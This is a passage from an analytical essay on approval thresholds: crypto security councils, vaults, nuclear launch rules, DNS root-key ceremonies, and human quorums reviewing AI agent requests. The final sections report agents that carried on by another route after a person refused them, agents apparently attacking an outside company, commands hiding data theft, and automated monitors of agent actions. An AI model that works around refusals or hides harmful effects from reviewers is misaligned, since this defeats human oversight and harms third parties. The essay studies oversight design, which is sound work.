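According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025), eleven of the twelve council members were available for a call 22 minutes after the first alert in October 2025. They then waited another hour for Arbitrum's developers to send them something to sign. Even a 1-of-12 rule would have saved at most 42 of the 127 minutes.

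The threshold had even less effect on speed in May 2026. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes a flaw that would have let anyone disable part of the voting system. The council had time to review the problem because an attacker's message would have had to wait seven days in a queue, where the council could stop it. Signing and execution took 1% of the total time.

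The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report* (2024) describes a different process for the September 2024 upgrade, in which members signed one by one as they finished their own checks of the new software and an outside audit of it. A lower threshold might have saved several hours, but with fewer independent checks. The council had its quorum by the evening of 22 September but waited until the 25th so that the people running Arbitrum's computers could install the new version.

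The three cases suggest that signers approve quickly when they only have to check one short instruction. L2BEAT's average of at least 24 hours for this council fits the software upgrade much better than the other two.

In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) checked the timing of 52 emergency interventions. The median time to contain the problem was about 30 minutes when a fixed set of key holders could act, 60 to 90 minutes for councils with a defined mandate, and days to weeks when the whole community had to vote. They conclude that concentrated authority is faster, but they do not compare thresholds, and some of their fixed sets of key holders can act with one signature.

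The extra half hour did not obviously make the councils less effective. Their containment success rate was 54%, against 38% for the fixed sets of key holders. This is weak evidence either way, because the sample has only nine council cases and the two groups handled different kinds of emergencies.

### How long does a thief leave the defenders?

*SoK* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) examined 181 incidents on two blockchains between 2018 and 2022 and found that 56% of the attacks took more than one transaction, which left defenders some time to step in. The others took a single transaction, so they could not be stopped however low the threshold was, and a pause could only prevent a repeat.

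The theft from Kelp DAO, which issues a token called rsETH, shows how much money a few minutes can save. On 18 April 2026, attackers made a bridge release 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, by feeding false information to the only verifier that checked its messages. QuillAudits (2026) reports that Kelp DAO's emergency group froze the main contracts 46 minutes later. Five and seven minutes after the freeze, the attackers tried to take another 40,000 rsETH and failed both times. BlockSec also reports the 46-minute delay and values one of the blocked attempts at about $95 million.

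If the group had taken ten more minutes, it would probably have lost that sum too. But even a ten-minute response would not have saved the first $292 million, because the attackers began to spend it at once. OpenZeppelin reports that they deposited 89,567 of the stolen tokens on Aave, a lending platform.

Some of the proceeds from the Kelp DAO theft went to Arbitrum, where the security council froze 30,766 ether. The council must have acted on the evening of 20 April, about 58 hours after the theft. The Arbitrum Foundation dates the freeze to 11:26pm Eastern time on 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) came out at 12:26am that day. The council recovered the money only because the thief had left it there. A commenter on Arbitrum's forum asked whether the freeze had taken hours or days, and thought a delay of days would be a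 reason to review the council's threshold or monitoring. The Foundation's notice gives no timeline, so it is unclear which, if either, caused the delay.

### A second approval for a nuclear first strike

The US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's approval, which is a 1-of-1 rule. The secretary of defence and senior officers normally advise the president, who may ignore them or not consult them. The launch can follow within minutes of the order.

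*The President and the Bomb* (Betts and Waxman, 2018) proposes requiring two approvals besides the president's for any nuclear launch order that is not a response to an enemy nuclear attack. The secretary of defence would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general that it was legal. Alternates would stand in for absent officials. Ignoring the alternates, this is a 3-of-3 rule in which each signer answers a different question.

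Betts and Waxman want to protect against impulsive orders from a president and false orders from an intruder or a malfunction. At present the last safeguard is an officer's refusal to obey. At a Senate hearing in 2017, a senator asked Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, what would happen if a president insisted on an order that a military lawyer thought illegal. Kehler replied that he would say he was not ready to proceed, but he did not know what would happen after that.

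Rachel Whitlark, a political scientist, argues against such limits in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* (2019). Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders it and never work otherwise, and she thinks additional approvals make the first requirement harder to meet. If an enemy doubts that the United States can act in time, it may be tempted to strike first, and allies who rely on American protection may want their own weapons. She mainly criticises a bill that would require a declaration of war by Congress, which has 535 members. She concedes that two officials could approve a launch faster than Congress, but she still objects to the delay and considers their approval unnecessary because defence leaders and military lawyers already take part in the planning. She would rather have them consult Congress in peacetime.

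The disagreement is largely about the deadline. Retaliation must be ordered within minutes, and Betts and Waxman exempt it from their rule. A president considering nuclear weapons after weeks of conventional war has time to wait for two signatures. The hard case is a strike to forestall an enemy launch that seems imminent, where Betts and Waxman admit that their rule could cause a problem. They answer that US forces can survive a first strike and hit back, so the country does not need to shoot first, and that conventional weapons should do as much as possible of any pre-emptive attack. This does not fully answer Whitlark, because her argument is also about what enemies and allies believe.

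The two officials might not be reachable. Arms Control Today (2018) reported that in exercises and real missile alerts over the previous decade, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes none of them joined the call. That supports Whitlark's fear of delay but undermines her assurance that advisers are already part of the process.

Alternates would help greatly. If each official has a 70% chance of being reachable within ten minutes, both would be reachable 49% of the time. With two equally reachable alternates for each official, the chance that each office would have someone available to sign is 95%. That chance would be lower if a single phone system failure could cut off all six people. Neither Whitlark nor Betts and Waxman estimate the delay in minutes, but the government could time the two certifications in its launch exercises, as the councils time their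 signatures.

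## Can one group be quick in an emergency and strict the rest of the time?

Betts and Waxman would let the president order retaliation alone but require two more approvals for a first strike. Other groups can also have two rules, such as requiring six of eight signers for ordinary decisions and only two in an emergency. If the signers can do anything under either rule, an attacker will call everything an emergency. With q = 1%, the chance of capture under the 6-of-8 rule alone is about three in 100 billion. Adding the emergency rule raises it to 0.27%, the same as for a 2-of-8 group.

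If a group has both a quick and a strict way to approve actions, an attacker needs to capture only one of them, so the system is at least as likely to be captured as the weaker of the two. The quick path is therefore safe only if an attacker could do less harm through it than through the strict one.

### One member to stop, six to change

In Buterin's proposal for rollup councils, the quick path can only buy time:

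1. Any one of the eight members can delay withdrawals for one or two weeks.
2. The others use the time to check the alarm and, if it is real, to collect six signatures for a repair.
3. If nothing is wrong, withdrawals go ahead when the delay ends.

If signers take an hour on average to reply, the first of eight answers after about 8 minutes and the sixth after 73, so letting any one member pause transfers stops the money about an hour earlier than waiting for six. An attacker has to silence all eight members to prevent a pause, but only three to block a repair that needs six signatures.

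The weakness of letting any one member delay withdrawals is false alarms. Using Buterin's figure of a 10% chance that a member is broken, the chance that at least one of eight is broken is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If that member could renew the delay at will, withdrawals might never resume. The delay must therefore end automatically, and each member must be limited in how often they can use it. If each can delay withdrawals once, for two weeks, broken members cause at most 1.6 weeks of delay on average, and at most sixteen weeks if all eight are broken.

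The council could also ask for more than one signature before a delay.

| Members needed to delay | Chance that broken members can do it | Average wait for an honest alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 8 minutes |
| 2 | 19% | 16 minutes |
| 3 | 3.8% | 26 minutes |
| 6 | 0.0023% | 73 minutes |

A second signature cuts the chance of a false alarm to a third and adds about eight minutes. That seems worthwhile unless the thief can finish in that time.

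A group also has to decide who may lift a delay early. If three of eight members can lift it, three broken members can undo an honest alarm. If lifting it takes six, three broken members can keep a false alarm going. Each has a 3.8% chance. A threshold of four or five lowers both chances to 0.5% or less. But a false alarm that expires by itself causes a delay of two weeks at most, while lifting an honest one may lose all the money, so six is the more sensible choice here.

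A stop does less damage if it affects fewer people. Elem and Talmon rank emergency powers by scope, from halting a whole network down to freezing one account. In their data, freezing single accounts or features contained attacks about as well as broader stops, and was slightly faster at the median. They call this partial support, but it suggests that one member should get the power to stop a single suspicious withdrawal before getting the power to stop all withdrawals.

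Sometimes a program can stop an attack. Elem and Talmon describe a system in which the computer that orders a network's transactions simulates each one and drops any that would break a rule the developers wrote. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (2024) describes a proposal to hold outgoing payments for, say, 24 hours and reverse them automatically if too much money is leaving. Such rules are hard to get right, and a thief who knows the limit can stay just below it, so the proposal also lets a majority of the community reverse a payment.

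### Approval by silence

A group can also let a small number of signers act while the rest have time to object. Take a council of eight:

1. Four members approve an action.
2. The council announces it and waits seven days.
3. The action takes effect unless at least three members object.

If everyone is watching, this is as strict as 6-of-8, since an attacker needs at least six members who do not object. But an absence no longer counts as an objection, so lockout now requires five missing members instead of three. With u = 5%, the chance of lockout falls from 0.58% under 6-of-8 to 0.0015%.

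The weakness is that an attacker needs only four signatures, as long as at least two of the other four members stay silent, perhaps because they are on holiday. Suppose four members have approved a theft. If each of the other four notices the announcement 90% of the time, the theft goes through 5% of the time. If each notices half the time, it goes through 69% of the time. If nobody is watching, the group effectively has a 4-of-8 rule.

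A proposer can time a proposal for when few people are voting. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a research plan for the Cardano blockchain, points out that participation probably drops at weekends and holidays and after a rush of proposals. If a proposal needs half of the active votes, and activity falls from 60% of all votes to 30%, an attacker needs 15% of all votes instead of 30%. The plan leaves open whether Cardano's voting records contain such dips.

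Unlike a veto, a fixed threshold protects a council from this version of the problem, because a proposal still needs four signatures in August. To protect the veto, the council can make the veto window longer than its members' usual holidays, or accept proposals only on set dates. It could also require six members to confirm that they have read the announcement, but then three absent members could block everything again.

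Many groups give the veto to a separate person or body. In decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), members vote with tokens, and blockchain programs often carry out the result. According to *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026), 38 of the DAOs in its sample let someone cancel a proposal, and eleven give this power to a dedicated authority. Without a veto, an attacker can buy tokens, vote for a harmful proposal and resell them at little cost, so the other voters have to turn out to defeat every attempt.

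A majority of the votes cast at Venus, a lending platform, backed a proposal to take over the treasury. The vetoer cancelled the proposal, and the money stayed in the treasury. But the vetoer could have cancelled any other proposal too, so whoever captures that position can paralyse the organisation but can't steal its money.

### Vaults

Vaults give an individual owner the same kind of protection. Möser, Eyal and Sirer proposed the first one, a program that holds every withdrawal for a set time, such as 24 hours, during which the owner can cancel it. The owner used the same key to start and cancel withdrawals, so Bartoletti, Lande and Zunino added a separate cancelling key that the owner rarely uses and a thief is less likely to find. But a single stolen key still ruined the vault, because the owner could not replace it.

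Kirstein, Grossman and colleagues (2021), in *Phoenix*, solved this with the following rules:

1. An everyday key, perhaps on a phone, starts a withdrawal.
2. The vault holds the money for the length of the delay.
3. A second key, kept somewhere like a bank safe, can cancel the withdrawal. It can also remove the everyday key, which cancels everything that key has started, and add a new one.
4. If nobody cancels, the money leaves.

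Losing either key does not lock the owner out. The safe key can create a new everyday key, and the everyday key can move the money to a new vault. A thief who steals the everyday key gets nothing, provided the owner checks the vault at least once in every delay period and can reach the safe key in time. With a 24-hour delay, the owner has to check every day. With a week's delay, the owner can check weekly but has to wait a week for every payment.

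Stealing the safe key causes a stalemate. The thief can create everyday keys and start withdrawals, but the thief and the owner can each cancel the other's withdrawals. The vault also has a lock that either side can extend and neither can shorten, so the owner doesn't have to keep cancelling forever. Kirstein and colleagues argue that a thief has little reason to steal a key that brings no money. A thief might still demand a ransom, but nobody can remove a safe key from the vault, so an owner who paid would have to trust the thief afterwards.

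The vault is also software, which calls for caution after the Parity freeze. Kirstein and colleagues checked the vault's code with a tool that compares a program against a mathematical description of what it should do. They found and fixed a bug that an attacker could have used to block the vault.

Swambo and colleagues built a Bitcoin vault that can send money to either of two quorums. The slow path sends it to a quorum of everyday devices after a time lock. The fast path uses a transaction signed in advance to send it straight to a recovery quorum, whose devices stay offline in distant places. Several computers watch the blockchain and raise the alarm if someone opens the vault without permission.

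A thief who has stolen the everyday quorum's keys can avoid that alarm by waiting for the owner to open the vault for an ordinary payment, then taking the money when the time lock expires. Swambo and colleagues therefore divide the money among many vaults and open them at a limited rate. If an owner splits $10 million equally among 100 vaults and opens one a week, the first theft takes $100,000, and the owner has a week to notice before the next vault opens.

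### Thresholds that fall with time

The designs so far protect against a sudden theft. A group can also prepare for a slow emergency, in which its keys disappear over the years. Ray and Saraswathi give the example of a company that holds Bitcoin:

1. For the first year, two of three executives must sign.
2. After a year, any one of them can sign.
3. After five years, the chairman can sign alone.

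The second rule covers the loss of two keys, and the third covers the loss of all three, for instance in a plane crash.

To find out when the threshold should fall, Ray and Saraswathi extend their earlier model. The owner's chance of meeting the threshold shrinks over time at a rate λ, so they multiply it by e^(−λt), and the attacker's chance shrinks at a rate γ. For a short stage at time t, their formula for the best ratio τ = m/n becomes

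τ² = [a + b − 2a × e^(γt)] / (ab)

where a and b again measure how quickly a higher threshold shuts out the owner and the attacker. With a = 1 and b = 2.5, the best ratio starts at 0.77. It drops to 0.63 once the attacker's chance has fallen by 20%, and to 0.51 after a fall of 30%. As the danger of theft recedes, the group has less reason to risk a lockout. (After a fall of 43%, the formula recommends no signatures at all, so the exact values deserve little trust.)

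The owner's rate λ doesn't appear in the formula. In this model, the owner's chance of meeting a threshold falls over time by the same proportion for every threshold, so their relative chances stay the same. Ray and Saraswathi conclude that the loss of the owner's keys doesn't by itself justify lowering the threshold over time.

This doesn't hold for separate keys, because lost keys are more likely to cause a lockout when the threshold is high. Suppose each of three keys has a 5% chance of being lost each year and a constant 1% chance of being in a thief's hands, and nobody replaces lost keys. The table gives the chance of capture plus the chance of lockout.

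| Time since the keys were last checked | 2-of-3 | 1-of-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| 10 years | 35% | 9.4% |

The two rules are equally good after a little over two years. On these figures, the company's threshold should fall, but one year is too early. If the executives check their keys every year and replace any that are missing, the threshold doesn't need to fall.

The threshold should rise if keys become more exposed with use. Ray and Saraswathi model this by letting the attacker's chance grow over time, which changes e^(γt) in the formula to e^(−γt). In the example, 25% growth in that chance raises the best ratio from 0.77 to 0.87. They say the threshold should rise only if the attacker gains faster than the owner loses keys. But λ is missing from this version too, so their formula gives a higher threshold for any gain.

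Raising the threshold on old keys is dangerous because some may already be lost, which could lock the owner out. Issuing a new set of keys replaces any lost ones and makes any stolen ones useless.

A thief can get around a falling threshold by waiting. Someone who has copied one executive's key can do nothing with it in the first year but can empty the account on the first day of the second. If the year counts from the last time the money moved, the executives can restart it by sending the money to a new address with new keys. If they forget, their 2-of-3 rule becomes 1-of-3 even though nobody has lost a key.

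### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into network addresses, and digital signatures let computers check that the answers are genuine. Those signatures depend on one root key. IANA, run by an affiliate of the internet names organisation ICANN, uses this key at a ceremony normally held every three months.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets different thresholds for routine use and for recovery. The device that holds the key works only if three of seven officers take part. If every such device failed, IANA would need five of seven recovery holders to decrypt the backup. All of them must come from outside IANA, ICANN and Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone.

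The routine path has a deadline and requires officers to travel, so it must tolerate absences. If each officer had a 20% chance of being absent, the 3-of-7 rule would fail 0.5% of the time and a 5-of-7 rule 15% of the time. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, organisers try to have at least four officers at each ceremony. The recovery path should almost never be needed, so a higher threshold there adds little difficulty in ordinary years. The recovery holders must prove once a year that they still have their shares.

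A faulty safe lock delayed the root key signing ceremony planned for 12 February 2020 by about four days but did not interrupt the service. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) reports that staff found the fault during maintenance on 11 February. On 15 February, Davies (2020) wrote in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that technicians had opened the safe and that the ceremony would start at midnight. IANA had a complete second site in Virginia in case the repair failed.

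The pandemic was harder on the rule. Officers live in different countries to make collusion difficult, and in April 2020 they could not travel. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) set out four options, in order of preference:

- hold the ceremony as planned;
- hold it with the three officers who lived in the United States, with no spare;
- hold it with staff in Los Angeles and no officers in the room;
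- stop signing the root zone.

Without a ceremony, signature checks would have begun to fail in July. ICANN held one near Los Angeles on 23 April with seven people in the facility. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that four officers had sent in the keys to their deposit boxes, which hold the smart cards that activate the device, and that staff stood in for them. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that different employees received the keys and that the officers followed the ceremony online. The participants also signed enough material for nine months instead of three, so that nobody had to travel again that year.

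When IANA first suggested using the cards without the officers present, Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that it would "shatter confidence" in the system. He had a point, because the officers who agreed to send their keys had still given a kind of approval but could no longer walk out if something looked wrong.

In a worse emergency, staff don't need even the officers' agreement. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), if the officers can't come and the signatures are about to expire, staff must film the event, attest to what they do and drill open the deposit boxes. Using the root key therefore takes three officers in normal times and none as a last resort. Dishonest staff would still have to get past their colleagues, and they would find it hard to hide a drilled box from the officer who owns it.

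### One person, on the record

IANA's last resort accepts that people can misuse the power and relies on others finding out. Some organisations go further and let one person override the normal rule. A careful version works like this:

1. One authorised person acts alone.
2. The system records the action somewhere that person cannot alter and alerts all the other signers.
3. The action lapses after a fixed time unless a full quorum confirms it.
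4. Someone who does not depend on that person reviews what happened.

A review deters employees who could damage their careers, but does little to deter a thief with a stolen key. If eight people can each use the override and each has a q = 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one of them is compromised is 7.7%. The override should therefore cover only actions the group can undo, or sums it can afford to lose.

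A temporary power without an expiry date can become permanent. Elem and Talmon compare emergency powers on blockchains with those of governments, and cite the state of emergency that Israel has renewed repeatedly since 1948. Some laws there depend on the declaration, which gives the government a reason to keep renewing it. If every renewal of an override requires the full quorum, the person who used it cannot extend it alone.

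### Which path would an attacker choose?

A thief and a saboteur would attack these designs in different places.

| Design | Easiest path for a thief | Easiest path for a saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| One of eight can delay, six can change | Six members, or, if the proof system has failed, three who refuse to repair it until the delays run out | One member, for up to two weeks |
| Four of eight approve, three can veto | Four members, in a week when fewer than three others are watching | Three members |
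| 2-of-3 that falls to 1-of-3 after a year | One key and a year's wait | Two keys, until the year is over |
| Vault with an everyday key and a safe key | The everyday key, if the owner misses one delay period | The safe key |
| Root key | Staff who misuse the disaster procedure | Both sites, until IANA publishes a new key |
| Recorded override | One person's key, before anyone reads the alert | One person's key, until the override lapses |

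Several of the thief's methods work only if nobody notices, so a group can gain as much from better monitoring as from a higher threshold. Consider the council on which four members approve and three can veto, again with a 10% chance that each member is broken. If honest members notice half of all announcements, the chance of capture is 0.35%. Requiring five approvals instead of four lowers it to 0.038%. Keeping four approvals but getting members to notice 90% of announcements lowers it to 0.037%, without making lockout more likely.

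## How many requests from fast AI systems can a human quorum review?

A council member who gets one announcement a week has time to read it properly. But an AI agent (a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as running commands) can ask for approval hundreds of times a day. At that rate, whether signers notice a harmful request depends on how long they can spend on each one.

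Suppose n signers each spend h minutes a day on reviews, and a proper check takes r minutes. The group has n × h minutes a day, and a request that needs m approvals uses m × r of them. The group's throughput, the number of requests it can properly review in a day, is therefore at most

n × h / (m × r)

If each signer in a 3-of-5 group has two hours a day and needs ten minutes per check, the group can handle 5 × 120 / (3 × 10) = 20 requests a day. If 1,000 requests arrive in a day, the group must fit 3,000 checks into 600 minutes, which leaves 12 seconds for each. That may be a low estimate of the load. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents multiply, and to risk approving them by reflex.

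| Rule | Requests a day at ten minutes per check | Time per check at 1,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 60 | 36 seconds |
| 2-of-5 | 30 | 18 seconds |
| 3-of-5 | 20 | 12 seconds |
| 4-of-5 | 15 | 9 seconds |
| 5-of-5 | 12 | 7 seconds |
| 3-of-9 | 36 | 22 seconds |
| 5-of-9 | 21 | 13 seconds |
| 11-of-21 | 22 | 14 seconds |

Three approvals take three times as much work as one, so tripling the threshold cuts a group's throughput to a third. Extra signers increase throughput much only if the threshold stays the same, but a 3-of-9 group is easier to capture than a 3-of-5 group. On these figures, a group that needs a bare majority can never reach 24 requests a day, because more than half of its members must review each request. Going from 3-of-5 to 11-of-21 requires sixteen more people and raises throughput by only two requests a day.

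To reach even these limits, the signers have to divide up the requests so that only three of them open each one. If all five check every request, they get through 12 a day whatever the threshold. But dividing up the requests makes each one slower, because the group has to wait for all three assigned signers. When signers take an hour on average to reply, the fastest three of five answer within 47 minutes on average, while three assigned signers need 110 minutes.

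If 25 requests arrive each working day and the signers can review 20, the backlog grows by five a day. After four weeks it reaches 100, and a new request waits a working week before anyone opens it. The signers can avoid this only by spending less time on each check.

### An agent that waits for people

Suppose an agent needs a 3-of-5 approval after every ten minutes of work. With an average wait of 47 minutes, it works for ten minutes out of every 57 and is idle 82% of the time. A 1-of-5 rule would still leave it idle 55% of the time.

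If the agent did its ten minutes of work in one minute, each cycle would only fall from 57 minutes to 48. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. The Decoder describes the same effect at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, where human code review has become the bottleneck.

An owner could run six of these agents to get the work of one that never waits, and the idle software may cost very little. This would not save the signers any time, because every ten minutes of agent work would still take thirty minutes of human checking. At 20 requests a day, five people spend a total of ten hours checking for three hours and twenty minutes of agent work.

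The result depends heavily on how often the agent has to request approval. An agent that works for seven hours between requests is idle only about 10% of the time, and a group that can review 20 requests a day could support 140 hours of agent work a day.

### How fast the agents work

*AI is now building AI*, by Raj, reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month. If those 30,000 agents made all of them, each made one about every 80 seconds, or about 35 in the time a 3-of-5 group takes to approve a single decision.

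Most of those decisions were probably trivial, such as opening a file, and nobody would send them to a quorum. But if each of the 30,000 agents asked for one approval a day, Anthropic would need 1,500 groups of five, or 7,500 signers, each available for two hours a day.

Anthropic relies on software instead. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automated monitor checks every action before it happens, usually within seconds, and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month. A second monitor checks the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and people see about 50 of those.

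At ten minutes a check, a 3-of-5 group could review 50 transcripts in two and a half days. Reviewing all 100,000 would take 1,000 such groups working five days a week. The reviewers therefore see one flagged transcript in 2,000, and they never see the ones the software ranks low. These figures come from Anthropic, which plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

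People can also be slow to learn what agents have already done. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company did not discover until 20 July 2026 that its own agents had probably attacked the startup Hugging Face on 11–13 July.

### What happens to attention

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. By default, Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, asks its user before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests according to a March figure, and 97% according to an August one. Those rates alone are weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the commands were probably safe to approve.

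Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives better evidence, from a coding study with 1,053 paid testers who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

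Anthropic has an interest in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so people guarding their own company's money might do better. Fast clickers get through more requests in a session, so some of the fall from 17% to 5% may be because they made up more of the testers who had already seen fifty. Simon Willison, a software developer, finds the fatigue easy to believe, but he wants independent confirmation of a separate claim in the same article, about attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads. Willison (2026) also notes that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

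People who expect threats seem to do much better at catching them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes an online game in which players knew that some commands were threats and still missed a third of the threats over 40,000 plays. They improved over the first few commands and then got worse towards the end of their runs. This is weak evidence, since the game was short and anyone could play. Still, the difference between missing a third and missing 86% suggests that a reviewer's expectations matter a great deal, although the people and the commands also differed.

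The kind of request matters too. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users refuse 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of the agent's plans. Users may refuse a plan simply because they don't like it, but they evidently read plans.

Reviewers cannot judge some requests from what they see, however long they look. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) classified 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the request showed a command without its effect. One example in the paper is an ordinary-looking instruction to run a setup script, where approval permits whatever the script contains. Drift's council members had the same problem with the instructions they signed. For such requests, r has to include the time to open and read the script.

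In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions also start with the permission checks switched off. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupt their agents more often. At least some of them have therefore gone from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

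Refusing doesn't always save time, either. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. Each new route can mean another request, which takes more of the group's time and gives it another chance to make a mistake. Practitioners in the study also said that they clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. If a group stops each version of a harmful action 80% of the time, at least one of five versions gets through 67% of the time.

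### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence against expecting a collapse comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the main version.

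The average number of pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that a program reviewed | 19% | 84% |

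The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment doubled. In the formula's terms, the minutes available hardly grew, so the minutes per request fell. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by sending work around its human reviewers.

Even so, the quality measures changed little. The share of pull requests that the company accepted fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code.

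This is good news for software teams, but it is weaker evidence about quorums. He and colleagues point out that their measures miss security incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Programs also took over much of the reviewing, and they may have caught problems that people no longer looked for.

The company's figures are compatible with Anthropic's experiment, because harmful requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the reviewers' chance of catching it falls from 80% to 5%, harmful approvals rise from 0.002% of all requests to 0.0095%. This nearly fivefold increase would not show up in a company's rate of undone changes. A software team can accept it if the team can reverse the bad change later, but a quorum that guards large payments exists to stop that one harmful request in 10,000.

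Reviewers outside this company also seem to be commenting less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI, and reports that human comments per thousand lines of code fell for all kinds of pull request. For code with no trace of AI, they fell to about the level for AI-written code. Reviewers seem to have less attention even for their colleagues' work, although fewer comments could also mean that there was less to criticise.

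### Are several tired reviewers safer than one attentive reviewer?

Three people have three chances to spot a problem, but whether that gives a quorum an advantage depends on what happens after one of them refuses. Under an ordinary 3-of-5 rule, one refusal doesn't block a request, because blocking takes three.

The next table compares this with a stricter arrangement, in which three reviewers see each request and any one of them can stop it. It assumes their errors are independent.

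| Chance that each reviewer catches a harmful request | 3-of-5, with all five reviewing | Three reviewers, any of whom can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 14% |
| 17% | 3.7% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 80% | 94% | 99% |

If each reviewer catches 17% of harmful requests, the rate Anthropic measured early in a session, a 3-of-5 group would catch less than 4%. A majority rule improves on its members only if each of them is right more than half the time, and below that it does worse than they do. Requiring every signer to approve always catches more than a single reviewer of the same quality would, but it lets any one signer block a legitimate request. With reviewers who catch 5%, it also does far worse than one attentive person who catches 80%.

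The reviewers' errors are probably not independent either, since they face the same queue and get tired on the same days. Suppose each of three reviewers is fresh half the time, catching 80% of harmful requests, and tired the other half, catching 5%. If any of them can stop a request and they tire at different times, together they catch 81%. If they all tire at once, they catch 57%. An attacker who waits for a busy day, when all three are tired, has a 14% chance of being caught on each request.

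Reviewers may also rely on each other. If three people each catch 20% because they assume the others are checking, together they do about as well as one person who feels solely responsible and catches 50%. Anthropic's testers decided alone, so the experiment doesn't show how strong this effect is.

Its figures do suggest that different reviewers miss the same things. Auto mode let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only six of those, or 5%. If the software's errors and the testers' errors had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16. A person and a program don't tire together or rely on each other in such a test, so the most likely explanation is that some harmful commands look harmless to everyone. Willison gives an example in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the tests, but the download tool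 steals data. Three signers could each review that command and see an ordinary preparatory step.

Signers' checks can also overlap because they use the same tools. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites a study in which developers who found an agent's code hard to review sometimes treated passing tests as evidence that the code was correct. If three signers all rely on the same test results, their three approvals reflect only one check.

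A group can spend thirty minutes of human time on a request by having three people check it for ten minutes each or one person check it for half an hour. If each reviewer needs five minutes to understand the request, three reviewers have fifteen minutes in total left to look for problems, while one reviewer has twenty-five. Three people may still find more if they know different things, such as the code, the accounts and the law.

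Even an attentive single reviewer can take a bribe or have a key stolen, and a quorum removes that danger only while its members are paying attention. Suppose a thief steals one key in a 3-of-5 group and uses it to approve a harmful request, which then goes to the other four signers. If each of them catches such a request 80% of the time, the thief gets the two missing approvals 18% of the time. If each catches it 5% of the time, the thief gets them 99.95% of the time.

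## Which decisions about fast AI systems can wait for a human quorum?

If all five members of a group check every request, they can properly review about a dozen a day, so they have to choose which dozen. Suppose that each signer spends ten minutes on a request and their time costs $120 an hour, so one review costs $100. Suppose also that one request in 10,000 is harmful and would lose the whole payment. The review is worth its cost if

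(1 / 10,000) × (chance that the group stops a harmful request) × (size of the payment) > $100

If each signer catches 80% of harmful requests, a 3-of-5 rule stops 94% of them, and review is worth its cost for payments above about $1.1 million. If the signers are tired and each catches 17%, the rule stops 3.7%, and review is worth its cost only for payments above $27 million. The cost of waiting raises both amounts. A human quorum therefore makes most sense for a few large decisions, and the company needs another way to handle the rest.

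### One quorum for one exact action

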